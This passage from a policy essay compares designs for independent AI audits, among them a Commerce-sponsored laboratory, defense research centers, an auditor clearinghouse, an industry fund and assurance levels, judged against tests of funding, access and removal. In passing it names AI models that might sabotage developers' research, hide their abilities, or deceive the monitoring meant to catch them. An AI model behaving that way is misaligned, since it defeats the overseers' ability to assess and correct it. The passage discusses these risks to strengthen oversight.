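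The Federation describes two possible sizes. The smaller, a prototype, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the larger to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University that works for the Defense Department. The institute has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

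That comparison understates what the larger laboratory would cost. The institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, including buildings and equipment. The government salary cap is roughly $200,000, while a new PhD at an AI company may earn about $400,000. At that salary, $130 million would hire 325 people and leave nothing for computers, although not everyone at the laboratory would be a researcher earning that much. The smaller version looks more realistic, but it would not be much larger than METR.

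The laboratory would also start late. Recent centers took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, so one announced in January 2027 would open in about July 2028. Developers will have replaced their current models several times by then. Part of the delay comes from rules that let outsiders object, which require at least three public notices over 90 days.

Commerce would also have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI evaluator, but says that federal hiring and pay rules hinder the center. If the center lacks the people to evaluate AI models, it may also struggle to notice when the laboratory evaluates them badly.

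The proposed tasks concern models more than the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor could correctly find that a public chatbot is safe but miss that employees use a more capable model with weaker safeguards. A laboratory that tested only the models it received could easily make this mistake.

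### A sponsor that promotes exports

The laboratory would have no commercial stake in AI, but its sponsor, the Commerce Department, has a political one. The department helps American companies sell abroad, and the Federation lists support for export promotion among the laboratory's purposes.

Suppose the laboratory found that a leading American model was easier to misuse for cyberattacks than its Chinese rival. Publishing the result would warn American users but hurt the sales campaign of the laboratory's sponsor. The sponsor could respond without suppressing the finding, by asking for more tests of Chinese models and fewer of American ones. The Federation's proposal already gives special attention to security problems in foreign models.

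The Federation could reply that exports depend on honest testing, because foreign buyers would soon stop trusting a laboratory that never criticized an American product. This is a good reply for flaws that buyers would discover themselves, but a weaker one for rare dangers, such as a model that might sabotage its developer's research, because buyers may never learn whether the laboratory was right.

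The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, and critics doubted that it could do both. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

The simplest protection would be a sponsor with no role in exports. If Commerce has to be the sponsor, Congress could require the laboratory to run the same tests on American and foreign models and send the results directly to congressional committees. A second sponsor would also help, as it did at RAND.

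The laboratory would also need freedom to change the question it is given. RAND's study of bomber bases succeeded because the analysts rejected the question the Air Force had asked. The Federation cites experts who think the best sponsors set "the what" and let laboratories determine "the how." That division would prevent micromanagement, but an export-minded sponsor could still control a laboratory by choosing its questions.

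### Using the centers that already exist

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified government assessment of AI models' hacking abilities without first creating a new laboratory. Developers who take part may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standards for this assessment and decides which models meet them. It proposes that existing Defense Department centers, including Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, serve as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which would avoid most of the 18-month delay.

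The Federation argues that these centers have no stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers' money. That makes them independent of the developers, but the proposal is meant to check the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors the listed Institute for Defense Analyses center, which works on communications and computing, so that center would be a poor choice for telling the NSA that its standards were wrong. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be better, though they too answer to the Defense Department.

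### A clearinghouse and a common fund

The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal is closer to the Gujarat scheme. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. The auditors would still make the judgments, but a company could no longer choose an auditor it expected to be lenient.

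The weakness is that companies can choose whether to pay the fee. If staying out also lets them avoid an audit, those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Customers and insurers might press them to join, but that may not be enough. Gujarat's factories faced closure for not submitting an audit, and about 30% still didn't submit one in a typical year of the experiment.

The clearinghouse might also be open to political pressure. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The Federation sees private auditors under federal oversight as a way around this problem. But an official who feared dismissal could still assign a lenient auditor to a favored company. Choosing among qualified auditors by public lottery would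 give the official much less discretion.

A common fund could work without a federal agency. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several such audits.

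Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. Boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspectors, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. AI companies suffer less of the harm from their products' worst failures. They would also share an interest in easy audits, so they should not choose who runs the fund.

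Evaluators would still need access and the right to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats those as separate design problems from who pays. That seems right, because a company that no longer chose its auditor could still withhold information from the auditor.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, in Boston, has relied on funders who distrust each other. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry founded it together in 1980 to study the health effects of emissions, and agreed to split its core costs about equally. The agency needed evidence that could support its rules, and carmakers feared that the rules would be too strict. One expert committee chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them regardless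 of which funder they favor.

The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s, after Harvard researchers found that people in cities with dirtier air died sooner. The government used this work to justify strict new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. Harvard instead gave the institute access to the data, and the institute chose an outside team, led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski, to redo the analysis. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings.

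A confidential second check of METR's redacted study of Anthropic could work the same way. Opponents of the air pollution rules had less reason to dismiss the institute's answer because they had helped pay for the institute. AI companies and their critics could likewise both help pay for the check.

But two features of the institute would be hard to copy. Carmakers don't own the air or people's medical records, so scientists could study pollution without their permission. Joint funding also works best when the funders want different answers. The Commerce Department and AI developers both want American AI to sell well abroad, so if they funded an institute equally, both funders would favor the same answers. Insurers would be a better second funder because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers a promising source of payment for this reason, though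 they don't yet recommend a particular payment model.

The institute mostly studies pollutants rather than the safety of one manufacturer's cars, so a study rarely threatens one funder in particular. That suggests using joint funding first for shared scientific questions, such as whether current tests can catch a model that hides its abilities. Judging one company's model would strain the arrangement much more.

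### How much assurance to ask for

Under any of these designs, an audit could range from a quick test to years of close inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some internal information | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
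| 2, moderate | Months or more | Detailed internal records and staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

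Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Brundage's coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get some of the resulting work, but critics can also use the levels to judge those organizations. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI looks most like level 1.

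An FFRDC would easily meet two of level 3's requirements, that the auditor stay for years and that someone other than the company pay it. Level 3 also requires authority to examine any system or decision, but FFRDC status alone would not give the center that authority over a private developer.

Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay their own auditors at levels 1 and 2, with safeguards such as disclosure and, at level 2, limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. That may be necessary while the field is small, and they want progress on alternatives to company payment by the end of 2026. But the evidence from Gujarat suggests that someone other than the company should start paying auditors earlier. Auditors at level 1 take much of what a company tells them on trust, so a lenient auditor would be especially hard to detect at that level.

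### The designs against five tests

An evaluator's independence depends on five things: who pays it, whether it can get evidence without the evaluated party's consent, what other interests it has, whether it can publish bad news, and who can remove it afterward. None of the designs for AI evaluation protects independence in all five respects as it stands. A better contract or a common fund could fix the payment problem in most of them, but a reliable right of access would probably take legislation.

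| Design | Payer | Access | Conflicts | Publication | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | Congress, through Commerce | Needs developers' consent unless a law or contract requires it | No stake in developers, but the sponsor promotes exports | Needs protection from the sponsor | Commerce can decline to renew |
| Existing defense centers | Defense Department | Models that developers submit voluntarily | No developer money, but one center's sponsor is the NSA | Classification would hide much of the work | Defense Department can end the task |
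| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through a fee | Weak if companies can stay out | Accreditation and neutral assignment | Needs its own guarantee | A company can't pick a replacement but might leave |
| Common industry fund | AI companies together | Needs companies' agreement | Depends on who runs the fund | Needs its own guarantee | The fund rotates assessors, and companies could stop paying |
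| Level 3 audit | Anyone but the company | Authority to examine everything | Strict financial disclosure | Redacted public version, full report to an oversight body | Long engagement makes removal harder |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and carmakers, about equally | Most evidence lies outside carmakers' control | Funders with opposing interests | Publishes results that disappoint either funder | Either funder can leave, but neither controls it alone |
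| Gujarat's new rules | Central pool | State law requires the audit | Random assignment and re-checks | Reports go to the regulator | Factories can't dismiss the auditor |
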